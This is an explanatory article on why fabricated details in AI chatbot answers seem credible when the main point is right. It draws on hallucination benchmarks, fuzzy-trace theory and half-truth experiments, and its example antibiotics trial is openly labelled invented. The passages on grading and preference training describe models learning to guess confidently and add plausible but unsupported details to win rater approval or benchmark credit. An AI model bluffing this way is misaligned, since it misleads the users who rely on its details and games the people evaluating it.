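# How a correct gist lends false credibility to fabricated details in AI answers

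## What are the gist and the details of an answer, and how might one affect belief in the other?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of what they write is false. Plausible falsehoods from these models are usually called hallucinations. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes hallucinations from most human misinformation because the model doesn't intend to deceive and isn't aware of being wrong. In many hallucinations, the main point is right but a detail, such as a date or source, is invented. Psychologists and AI researchers therefore have reason to ask whether a correct main point leads people to believe the invented details.

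Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether antibiotics will cure a cold, and gets this reply:

> No, antibiotics do not cure a cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A trial published in March 2011 gave antibiotics or a placebo to 1,846 adults with colds, and the two groups recovered at the same speed (Harlow and Dente, "Antibiotics and the Uncomplicated Cold").

The medical claim is correct, but the trial and all its details are made up. The claim is worth stating because many people believe otherwise. *The Psychology of Misinformation Across the Lifespan* (Edelson, Reyna and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of Americans in a national survey thought that antibiotics kill viruses.

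| Claim | Part of the answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics do not cure a cold | Gist | True |
| Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria | Gist (the reason) | True |
| The trial appeared in March 2011 | Detail (date) | Fabricated |
| 1,846 adults took part | Detail (figure) | Fabricated |
| Both groups recovered at the same speed | Detail (finding) | Fabricated, though it agrees with the gist |
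| Harlow and Dente wrote it up under that title | Detail (citation) | Fabricated |

The *gist* of an answer is its main claim, which remains when every specific is removed. A *detail* is a specific attached to the gist, such as a name, date, number, quotation or citation. A *fabricated detail* is one that the model produced without support in its sources or in fact. This definition excludes errors that the model took from a source. Shao gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

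The word "gist" comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and judgement. Edelson and colleagues use it to distinguish verbatim truth, which concerns precise details, from gist truth, which concerns underlying meaning. Either can be present without the other. One of their examples is a headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Every detail was accurate, but the gist, that the vaccine killed the doctor, was unfounded. The reply about colds has a correct gist but fabricated details.

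### Which details matter

A person with a cold can ignore the figure of 1,846, but readers will act on some other details. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* tested several chatbots on questions about HIV medicines. One of them, Doubao, advised leaving two hours between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid, while the researchers give four hours as the safe interval. A patient who remembers only to keep the two apart has the right gist but still has to choose a number of hours, and the wrong number can weaken the treatment.

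A citation can matter to one reader and not to another. The person with the cold has no use for the reference to Harlow and Dente, but a student who copies it into an essay has a problem, and so does a lawyer who cites an invented case in court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, typically fake citations. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to the vendor Vaquill, which took the figure from the site.

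In the English case *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Mr Justice Ritchie, 2025), a homeless man's barrister cited five cases that do not exist, one of them in support of a sound argument. The other side suspected AI, but the judge made no finding on that because the barrister had not given sworn evidence. Part of the claim misstated the statute. But Ritchie thought the argument about the council's failure to consider the man's medical evidence was logical and fair in law. "The submission was a good one," he wrote, and he was baffled that it relied on a fake case. He still ordered the barrister and the solicitors to pay £2,000 each.

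Whether a claim belongs to the gist or the details of an answer depends on the question. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers from a language model and had a model falsify the piece of information that mattered most for each question. In the answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, "Apache" became "Sioux", and the rest of the paragraph stayed as it was, including a remark that Geronimo was a respected warrior and not a hereditary chief. The altered answer gets the gist wrong for that question. If someone had instead asked whether Geronimo was a hereditary chief, the same paragraph would get the gist right, and "Sioux" would be a false detail.

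Sorting claims into gist and detail therefore has to start from the question. Wanner and colleagues had a language model do this, labelling each claim as vital, okay or less important to the user's query. For questions with a single right answer, the typical response broke into about 22 claims, of which only about four were vital. An ordinary answer can therefore contain many errors that don't affect its main point. But some answers have no gist apart from the detail, as when a user asks for someone's birthday and the date is the whole answer.

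Linguists study a similar distinction, which they call "at-issueness". On one account surveyed in Koev's *Notions of At-issueness*, a statement is at issue if it bears on the question under discussion and the speaker has phrased it as a contribution to that question, not as an aside. Koev illustrates the difference with the sentence "Edna, a fearless leader, started the descent." A listener who replies "That's not true" denies that Edna started the descent. To dispute that she is a fearless leader, the listener has to bring it up separately. A false detail in an aside therefore takes a little more effort to challenge, at least in conversation. Only experiments can show whether readers also check asides less carefully.

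Koev's survey also includes a test of relevance, which suggests that "decorative" isn't quite the right word. A statement is relevant if its being true would change the probability of at least one possible answer. The claim about the imaginary trial is relevant because such a trial, had it taken place, would be evidence that antibiotics do not cure colds. Believing the detail can therefore also lead a reader to believe the gist, as when a doubtful reader accepts the correct advice because of a study that never happened.

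### Four routes to accepting an invention

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that plausible citations and mostly correct summaries "slip past users". That describes the problem fairly but doesn't explain it, since a reader can come to accept a fabricated detail in at least four ways.

In carry-over, the correct gist raises belief in the detail. A reader who knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses sees that the answer got this right, gains some trust in the source, and so trusts what it says about the trial. Or the reader accepts the trial because it fits what they already believe. Edelson and colleagues similarly argue that "gist plausibility", which means being true in principle but not necessarily in the particulars, probably determines whether people accept misinformation.

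If carry-over occurs, readers should believe the same detail less when the gist is changed from true to false. Testing this requires a detail that fits both versions equally well, such as the date of the trial or the number of participants. The trial's finding would be unsuitable because it would contradict a false gist, so readers might doubt it on logical grounds alone. Some carry-over is reasonable if models that get the gist right usually get the details right too.

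**Oversight.** The reader knows enough to reject the detail but doesn't use that knowledge. In the standard demonstration, the Moses illusion, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", although they know that Noah was the man with the Ark. If oversight is the cause, the same reader should correct the error when asked about that detail alone, and pointing at the detail should help. Oversight can happen without a true gist. It can't explain belief in Harlow and Dente, because there is nothing to know about them. It is a more likely explanation for "Sioux", especially since the same sentence in the altered paragraph went on to place Geronimo in a band of the Chiricahua Apache.

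**Ignorance.** The reader cannot tell real details from invented ones. If so, readers will believe both equally when they are of the same sort, whatever the gist. A search or prior knowledge helps, but reading more carefully does not, and a general warning about AI errors should make the reader doubt the real details as much as the false ones. The consulting firm Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited non-existent research and included an invented quotation from a judgment. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem. Rudge had never heard of a book attributed to a law professor at the same university, and found that its title lay outside the professor's field. Most readers of the 237-page report on welfare compliance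 could not have done that.

In **tolerance**, the reader notices the invented detail and has little belief in it, but does not count it against the answer. Langdon, Helgason and colleagues argue in *It's not literally true, but you get the gist* that people will condone and even spread a claim they recognise as literally false if they think it true "in spirit". Deloitte removed the invented material from its report and wrote that the changes in no way affected the findings and recommendations. The solicitors in the Haringey case wrote of "cosmetic errors", which Ritchie called grossly unprofessional. Both were defending their own work, so they are poor evidence of how a disinterested reader would react.

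Only carry-over would mean that a correct gist makes fabricated details more credible. Inattention, lack of knowledge and low standards would leave readers just as exposed to those details, but each would need a different remedy.

In practice, these routes overlap. A reader who cannot check a detail has to judge it by the nearest evidence, the quality of the rest of the answer, so ignorance leaves the most room for carry-over. Tolerance causes researchers more trouble. People may well forgive an invented source more readily when the main point is right, so a correct gist could raise overall ratings even if nobody believed the source. To distinguish tolerance from belief, a study has to ask about the detail itself.

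Anecdotes seldom show whether a correct gist made false details believable. The claim against Haringey dates from August 2024. A deputy High Court judge gave permission for it to proceed that October, and the council did not query the five cited cases until February 2025. The judgment does not show whether the strength of the medical evidence made the citations look sound or whether nobody looked them up. In August 2025, Shao called the persuasiveness of hallucinations speculative and in need of empirical validation.

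### How a model comes to invent a detail

A language model first trains on a very large body of text, from which it learns what plausible text looks like. Common knowledge appears there many times in different words, so the model reproduces it reliably. Birthdays are harder to learn because, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, no pattern in the data connects a person to a date. If the training text rarely or never includes a person's birthday, hundreds of dates are about equally plausible, and the model can still produce a correctly formatted one.

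"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper co-written by Adam Kalai, describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. When three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title. All three were believable titles for a computer science thesis, but none was correct.

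Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model whose probabilities match its training text well must invent arbitrary facts at some minimum rate, even if the text is free of errors. That rate depends on how many such facts appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, such a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This explains much of why a true gist and a false detail turn up together, because the gist has usually appeared in many places and the detail in few.

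But the argument doesn't explain why models invent books and articles, since, as Kalai and Vempala note, these tend to be mentioned more than once. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, models invented half or more of their references on some questions about the skin disease rosacea.

The later stages of training, when developers adjust the model to be more useful, may also contribute. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank or a wrong one. The student therefore guesses, and guesses precisely, because "September 30" might earn the point where "sometime in autumn" would not. Most of the tests developers use to compare models are scored this way, so a model that admits uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical model that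 always guesses.

### Preference comparisons and reward models

Developers also train models on people's opinions of their answers. In a *preference comparison*, a person (a rater, or annotator) reads a request and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score new answers that no person has read, and the developer uses these scores to train the language model further, so that it produces higher-scoring answers. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

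The language model therefore learns to supply whatever raters like. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this as one of three main explanations of hallucination, along with the statistical argument and a proof that no model can be right about every possible input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, arguing that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible fabrication earns more reward than an admission of ignorance. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences has reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both could be true, because raters have a fair chance of recognising a false gist, such as a conspiracy theory, but would find it much harder to judge a detail like the number of adults in a trial from 2011.

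Suppose a rater compares the earlier reply about colds with one that gives the same correct advice but mentions no trial. The rater might choose the version with the trial because the correct advice made the trial credible, or because they had no way to check it. Another rater might know the reference was fake and like the explanation anyway. A preference comparison alone records which answer was chosen but not the reason, so the reward model gets the same training signal in all three cases.

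## If the gist of an AI answer is right, how likely are its details to be right?

A rater who cannot check the imaginary trial from 2011 might reason that an answer with sound medical advice probably has sound details too. How reliable this reasoning is depends on how often models get details wrong, and whether those errors occur mainly in answers whose gist is also wrong. The usual way to find out is to split long answers into single claims and check each one.

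### Counting facts in biographies

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. An OpenAI model broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators revised the result. Other annotators then looked in the English Wikipedia and marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of an answer y is

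> f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (number of facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the people it did not decline to write about.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but the kinds of error they made are still instructive. Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts by type of error. In the largest group, a third of the facts, a word or number in a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the answer. The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2020, but the answer gave the date as 25 November 2023. The baseball player Eric Hacker had been Pitcher of the Week, but the answer said Pitcher of the Year. Citations didn't help identify such errors, because 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one, compared with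 36.0% of supported sentences.

FActScore gives every fact the same weight. An answer with twenty facts and one error scores 95%, whether the error is a middle name or the thing the user asked about. It also ignores omissions. Min and colleagues cite a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. Wanner and colleagues' labels for vital and less important claims address the equal weighting. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also addresses it, by measuring how much of the relevant information an answer covers, weighted by importance. Most published rates still count all claims equally, so they average gist and details together. Because a typical long answer has many more details than main points, the average mostly reflects the details.

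### Checking claims with a search engine

Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieved passages from Wikipedia and asked a language model whether each fact was true. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, but an average can be accurate even when many individual judgements are wrong. ChatGPT was the better checker of individual facts, though most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support.

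Wikipedia covers famous people well and much else badly. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced a checker that uses Google instead, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), together with a set of questions called LongFact. LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, among them the arts, chemistry and historical events, according to *IUQ* (2026). Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, describe how SAFE works:

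1. A language model extracts claims from the answer and words each one so that it makes sense alone.
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query and gets back short snippets from Google's results. It does this five times, taking the earlier results into account.
3. The model then reasons about whether the snippets support the claim.

SAFE's weak point is its reliance on snippets. It may reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a PDF and no snippet contains it. It may also accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it.

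Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. For each claim, the students judged separately whether the cited source was real and correctly described, and whether it supported what the answer attributed to it. They agreed on 93.5% of the sources and 92.5% of the contents. SAFE matched their consensus on 94.0% of the sources but only 81.8% of the contents. So SAFE was about as good as a person at checking sources, but clearly worse at checking whether they supported the claims.

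Fan and colleagues' own checker, which opens the full text, reached 87.9% on content. But they were testing a rival to their own tool, and the two differed by about seven judgements on 120 claims, so the ranking is less certain than the general difficulty with content. Despite its limits, the sequence of splitting, searching and verifying was still the common approach in September 2026, when *EAVer* (2026) proposed grouping related claims to avoid repeating searches.

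### What recent models get wrong

Published error rates for long answers now range from about 1% to over 90%. Fan and colleagues report a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on the LongFact test, even without web access. They consider the test nearly exhausted because the web documents its topics extensively.

*HalluHard* is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, and a claim fails if the source is wrong or does not support it. In one failure, a model correctly cited SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrongly added that it covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions were required to have answers that do not change over time.

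Claude Opus 4.5 had an average failure rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the rates were 38.2% and 53.8%. On questions about research papers, GPT-5 with extended reasoning but no search failed on 87.3% of claims, although its model family had made almost no errors on LongFact.

Two things account for that gap. Half of the papers behind the research questions had between 5 and 30 citations, so little had been written about them. The standard is also stricter, because a true claim fails if the cited paper does not contain it. The *HalluHard* rates therefore overstate how many details are false, though a detail its source does not support is still a problem for anyone who relies on that source. The tested models have also since had successors, and Fan and colleagues found that more capable models generally did better.

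Figures for ordinary use come from the developers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the earlier reasoning model o3. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI advertised an internal hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced how that figure fell to 2% in one version of the announcement and then went back up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the documentation did not even give the number of test items. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell what kind of error the 4.2% refers to.

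OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, which uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and measures the share of answers with any error. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, and warned that error rates in flagged conversations are much higher than in normal use.

### Why scores on short questions are a poor guide

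The most widely quoted hallucination rates come from short questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These rates measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not how much of what it writes is false.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 90 correctly and has the same 59% rate gives about six wrong answers, or 6% of its answers. On this test, GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but it gave wrong answers to much of the rest instead of declining.

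By contrast, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses "hallucination rate" for the share of wrong claims among all the claims in a long answer, which is one minus the FActScore. The two rates can't be converted into each other. The tests also differ because in a long answer the model, not the tester, chooses which specifics to mention, and it can leave out a date it doesn't know. That should make long answers safer. But Fan and colleagues found that models declined far more often on short questions than in open-ended writing, and Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the end of a biography, which no single-fact question could reveal. A guessing rate of 59% means that a gap in the model's knowledge may not show in its answer, but it isn't the probability that any particular detail is wrong.

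### Why specifics fail more often than general claims

Kalai and colleagues explain errors by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and recognising one. Imagine a pile of statements in which half come from error-free training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors:

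> err ≥ 2 × err_sort − V/E − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_sort is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and is normally small after the first stage of training.

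If the training text never mentions a person, nothing distinguishes their real birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so the model sorts right dates from wrong ones no better than a coin toss and err_sort is close to one half. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364. The formula then puts the error rate at no less than about 99% minus δ. For a yes-or-no question, V/E is so large that the formula sets no minimum error rate, and a blind guess is right half the time. The gist of an answer often has only a few plausible alternatives, while a date, a sample size or a page number has hundreds.

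By a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one never seen before. So if many birthdays appear only once in a text, perhaps in an obituary, many others are probably missing from it.

The measurements fit this account. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search. Min and colleagues also suggest that biographies get less accurate as they go on, partly because training text repeats the opening facts, such as nationality and profession, most often, and partly because early errors lead to later ones. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the models' trouble with research papers: titles circulate widely online, but a paper's details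 often appear only in its full text.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some invented. Models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented ones. They struggled more with the real ones, perhaps because knowing a little about an item made them more likely to guess. This matters for the imaginary cold trial because real trials of antibiotics for colds exist, and the model's training data probably includes some of them.

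Models don't have to invent details. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others. Their formula applies to models after the first stage of training, and later stages could teach a model not to answer when it is unsure. They think this hasn't happened because of how models are graded. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Right-or-wrong grading also gives a model no reward for leaving out a dubious detail.

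They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 90% sure breaks even on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). A model that is only 30% sure of a year would lose an average of six points by giving it, whereas under ordinary grading it would gain an average of 0.3.

Scores for long answers can create the same incentive. Many researchers now combine precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, with a form of recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) used K values of 20 and 19, the median numbers of claims in an earlier set of answers.

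If the target is 20 correct claims, an answer with ten claims, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. An answer with 40 claims, ten of them false, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.86. The score has to include recall, because otherwise a model could get full marks with a single safe sentence. But training a model to maximise this score would reward it for adding details that were only fairly likely to be right.

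### When a right gist is good evidence

A right gist tells a reader something about the details only if it tells them something about the source. Suppose a source has a 0.5 chance of knowing the details of a subject. If it knows them, any one detail is right 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 10% of the time. Before seeing the gist, a reader should give the detail a probability of

> 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

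Now suppose the question is hard. A knowledgeable source gets the gist right 95% of the time, and an ignorant one 50% of the time. The reader checks the gist and finds that it is right.

> Chance of a right gist: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725
>
> Chance that the source knows, given a right gist: 0.475 ÷ 0.725 = 0.655
>
> Chance that the detail is right: 0.655 × 0.9 + 0.345 × 0.1 = 0.62

The rise from 0.50 to 0.62 is a rational carry-over from the gist to the details. If the gist is common knowledge, nearly every source gets it right, say 98% of knowledgeable sources and 95% of ignorant ones.

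> Chance of a right gist: 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.965
>
> Chance that the source knows, given a right gist: 0.490 ÷ 0.965 = 0.508
>
> Chance that the detail is right: 0.508 × 0.9 + 0.492 × 0.1 = 0.51

Any current chatbot can produce the advice about antibiotics and colds, for example, so the advice is almost no evidence that the chatbot knows about a particular trial. A reader who didn't already know the advice may be more impressed by it, but also can't tell whether it is right.

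The calculation assumes that the gist and the detail are connected only through the source's knowledge, so it applies to the trial's date or sample size but not to its finding.

A wrong gist is much stronger evidence than a right one. For the hard question, it lowers the chance that the source knows to 0.025 ÷ 0.275, or 0.09, and the chance that the detail is right to 0.17. For the common-knowledge question, the chance that the detail is right falls to 0.33. An experimenter who shows some people a true gist and others a false one should therefore expect a large difference in belief even if readers are rational, mostly because the false gist lowers belief. The experiment also needs a group who see the detail with no gist or a neutral one to show that a true gist raises belief. Showing that it raises belief too far requires knowing how often the source's details are right.

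### How closely accuracy on main points and details goes together

The benchmarks give no direct figure for the correlation between gist and detail, because few of them separate the two, but there is some indirect evidence. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If each fact had an independent 58% chance of being right, nearly 90% of sentences of that length would be mixed. The comparison is rough because sentences vary in length, but that variation can't explain the whole gap. Right facts tend to occur together, and so do wrong ones, as one would expect if the model is much more accurate about some people than others.

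For research questions, *HalluHard* reports the share of claims with a bad source, the share with unsupported content and the share with either fault. We can calculate from these figures how often the content is supported when the source is real and correctly described.

| Model | Source is sound | Content is supported, all claims | Content is supported when the source is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
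| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.4% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 71.9% | 26.2% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 93.0% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and web search | 93.6% | 48.4% | 50.6% |

Without search, finding that the source is sound adds eight to ten percentage points to the chance that the content is supported. With search, it adds only two to five points, because nearly all the sources are already sound. The same thing happened in the calculation when the gist became common knowledge. A reader who looks up a GPT-5.2 citation and finds that the paper exists learns very little about whether the paper contains what the answer attributes to it.

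This is only an analogy to gist and detail, because a citation is itself a detail. Part of the link is also true by definition, since a paper that does not exist cannot support anything. A proper test would label the main claim of each answer, as Wanner and colleagues did, and compare how often details are correct in answers that get the main claim right and in answers that get it wrong.

There is even less evidence about people. Min and colleagues found human-written biographies substantially more accurate than those of any model they tested, but average accuracy doesn't show whether a writer who gets the main points right also gets the dates right. Still, there is reason to expect people to differ from models. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the consequences of bluffing outside school, and someone who is unsure of a date will often leave it out.

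Suppose that someone who knows a subject always mentions a particular detail, and someone who doesn't mentions it only a fifth of the time. Hearing the detail then raises the chance that the speaker knows the subject from 0.50 to 0.83, and the chance that the detail is right to 0.77, even before the listener considers the gist. If a model supplies the detail whether or not it has learned the subject, the detail's presence is no evidence of accuracy. Readers who judge a chatbot's answers as they would a person's may therefore trust its details too much.

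### Many details in one answer

Even when each detail is a good bet, a whole answer may not be. The probability that several independent details are all right is the product of their separate probabilities. For twenty details that are each 95% reliable, it is

> 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so almost two answers in three contain at least one wrong detail. At 99% reliability the figure rises to 82%, and to reach 90% each detail would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Every added detail lowers the chance that the whole account is true, although it can make the account seem more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

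Twenty is a realistic number of claims, since the medians in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* were 19 and 20, and longer reasoning can increase it. When Fan and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high reasoning effort on legal questions, the number of different references in the claims they sampled rose from 734 to 1,073, while the failure rate hardly changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%. A user who asks for a more thorough answer may therefore get more wrong details as well as more right ones.

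For the same reason, the score depends on whether facts, sentences or whole answers are checked. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests long research reports, marks a sentence as contradictory or inconclusive if any part of it is. If sentences average 4.4 independent facts and each fact has a 95% chance of being right, about 80% of sentences pass. The same report could then be described as 95% accurate by fact or 80% accurate by sentence. A single verdict on a whole answer is stricter still and doesn't show which claims are wrong, which is one argument for asking raters about each claim.

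Errors in real answers are not independent, as the biographies showed. If 95% of details are right on average, the share of twenty-detail answers with no errors could be anywhere from zero to 95%. It would be zero if every answer had exactly one error, and 95% if 5% of answers got every detail wrong and the rest got everything right. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic give some idea of where real use falls in this range.

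| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A hundred answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5 would contain about 720 correct claims and 34 incorrect ones, but only about five of the answers would have a major error. If those five contained all 34 incorrect claims, each would have about seven, which is roughly how many claims a whole answer usually contains. Most of the incorrect claims are much more likely to be minor and scattered among answers with no major error. A reader who judged those answers by their main points would have good reason to trust them, but some of the details would still be wrong.

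## Does a true statement make a false one beside it more believable?

Getting a hard question right is some evidence that an answer's details are right too, but getting an easy one right is hardly any evidence, because almost any source could do it. Only experiments can show whether people judge details this way. The closest experiments used trivia statements, invented social media posts and lies about personal experiences, so applying their results to chatbot answers takes some care.

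### The half-truth effect

Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022) report the most direct test in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*. They first had 383 students rate 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified crops. They kept the statements that the students correctly recognised as true or false, provided that liberals and conservatives agreed.

They then joined pairs of statements with "therefore" and presented each pair as a social media post. One post began with the true claim that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses, and continued with the false claim "therefore sustainability is about choosing the environment over people". Other posts had a false claim followed by a true one, two true claims, or two false ones. Each of 287 participants saw one post and rated how truthful and honest it was, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The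 score is the average of the two ratings.

| First claim | Second claim | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 5.3 |
| True | False | 5.0 |
| False | True | 4.1 |
| False | False | 4.0 |

Posts that opened with a true claim scored about a point higher than posts that opened with a false one, whether the second claim was true or false. Barchetti and colleagues call this the half-truth effect. Changing the second claim from true to false lowered the score by only 0.3 after a true opening and 0.1 after a false one, and neither drop was statistically significant.

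The scores for true-false and false-true posts differed by 0.9 points, so participants can't have judged the two halves separately and averaged them. Because every statement appeared in both positions, averaging would have given both kinds of post the same score.

Barchetti and colleagues explain the effect as carry-over from the opening. In their account, a true opening makes the writer seem credible and the reader more accepting, while a false opening does the opposite. But they didn't measure credibility or frame of mind, and there is a simpler explanation. Participants rated the whole post, not its false half, so they may have judged it by its opening and paid little attention to the rest. The true-false posts would then score about as well as the true-true ones, as they did, even if participants had only overlooked the false claim, or perhaps tolerated it, without believing it.

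The experiment also had no post with a neutral opening, so the gap of about a point may come mainly from false openings lowering the scores.

The second experiment adds to that suspicion. Its 425 participants rated posts about genetically modified crops and took a test of "bullshit receptivity", which measures how profound people find grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty".

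| Receptivity | True, true | True, false | False, true | False, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| High | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The half-truth effect appeared only in people with low receptivity. Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this, because people who accept empty sentences may not check whether an opening is true, so a false one doesn't put them off. Compared with the medium group, the low group scored posts with a true opening about 0.3 points lower and posts with a false opening about 1.2 points lower. It looks more as though these readers noticed the false openings and marked those posts down than as though true openings won them over. If true openings had won them over, one would expect them to score those posts higher than the other groups did, but they scored them lower.

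Participants later saw the post again, annotated with criticism of its claims or its logic, and then re-rated the original. The highly receptive group now showed the effect too, with scores of 3.4 and 3.5 after a true opening and 2.7 after a false one. This fits the idea that the effect depends on readers noticing that an opening is false.

The difference by receptivity is less certain than the basic effect. The published results for the second experiment repeat the group sizes of the first, which add up to 287 rather than 425, so it is unclear how many people each mean represents. Studies of related effects also disagree about which personal traits matter. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, attribute much of this disagreement to unreliable measurement. Reliability improves when each person judges more statements, but Barchetti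 and colleagues' participants each judged only one post.

These posts also differ from a typical AI answer in two ways. Students had recognised the false claims as false, whereas a reader usually can't recognise an invented sample size, which might make the effect stronger for fabricated details. On the other hand, the posts joined the two claims with "therefore", which presents them as one argument and invites a single verdict. The effect might be weaker for a detail such as a trial's sample size of 1,846 adults, which doesn't follow from the claim that antibiotics do not cure colds and wouldn't be presented as if it did.

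### Familiar claims with an unfamiliar part

Readers have often heard the correct gist of an answer before, and that familiarity might make the whole answer seem true. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the standard experiment, as Zajdler and Schnuerch describe it, participants first do a simple task with a set of statements, such as rating how interesting each one is. A few minutes to several weeks later, they judge the truth of a second set, half repeated from the first and half new.

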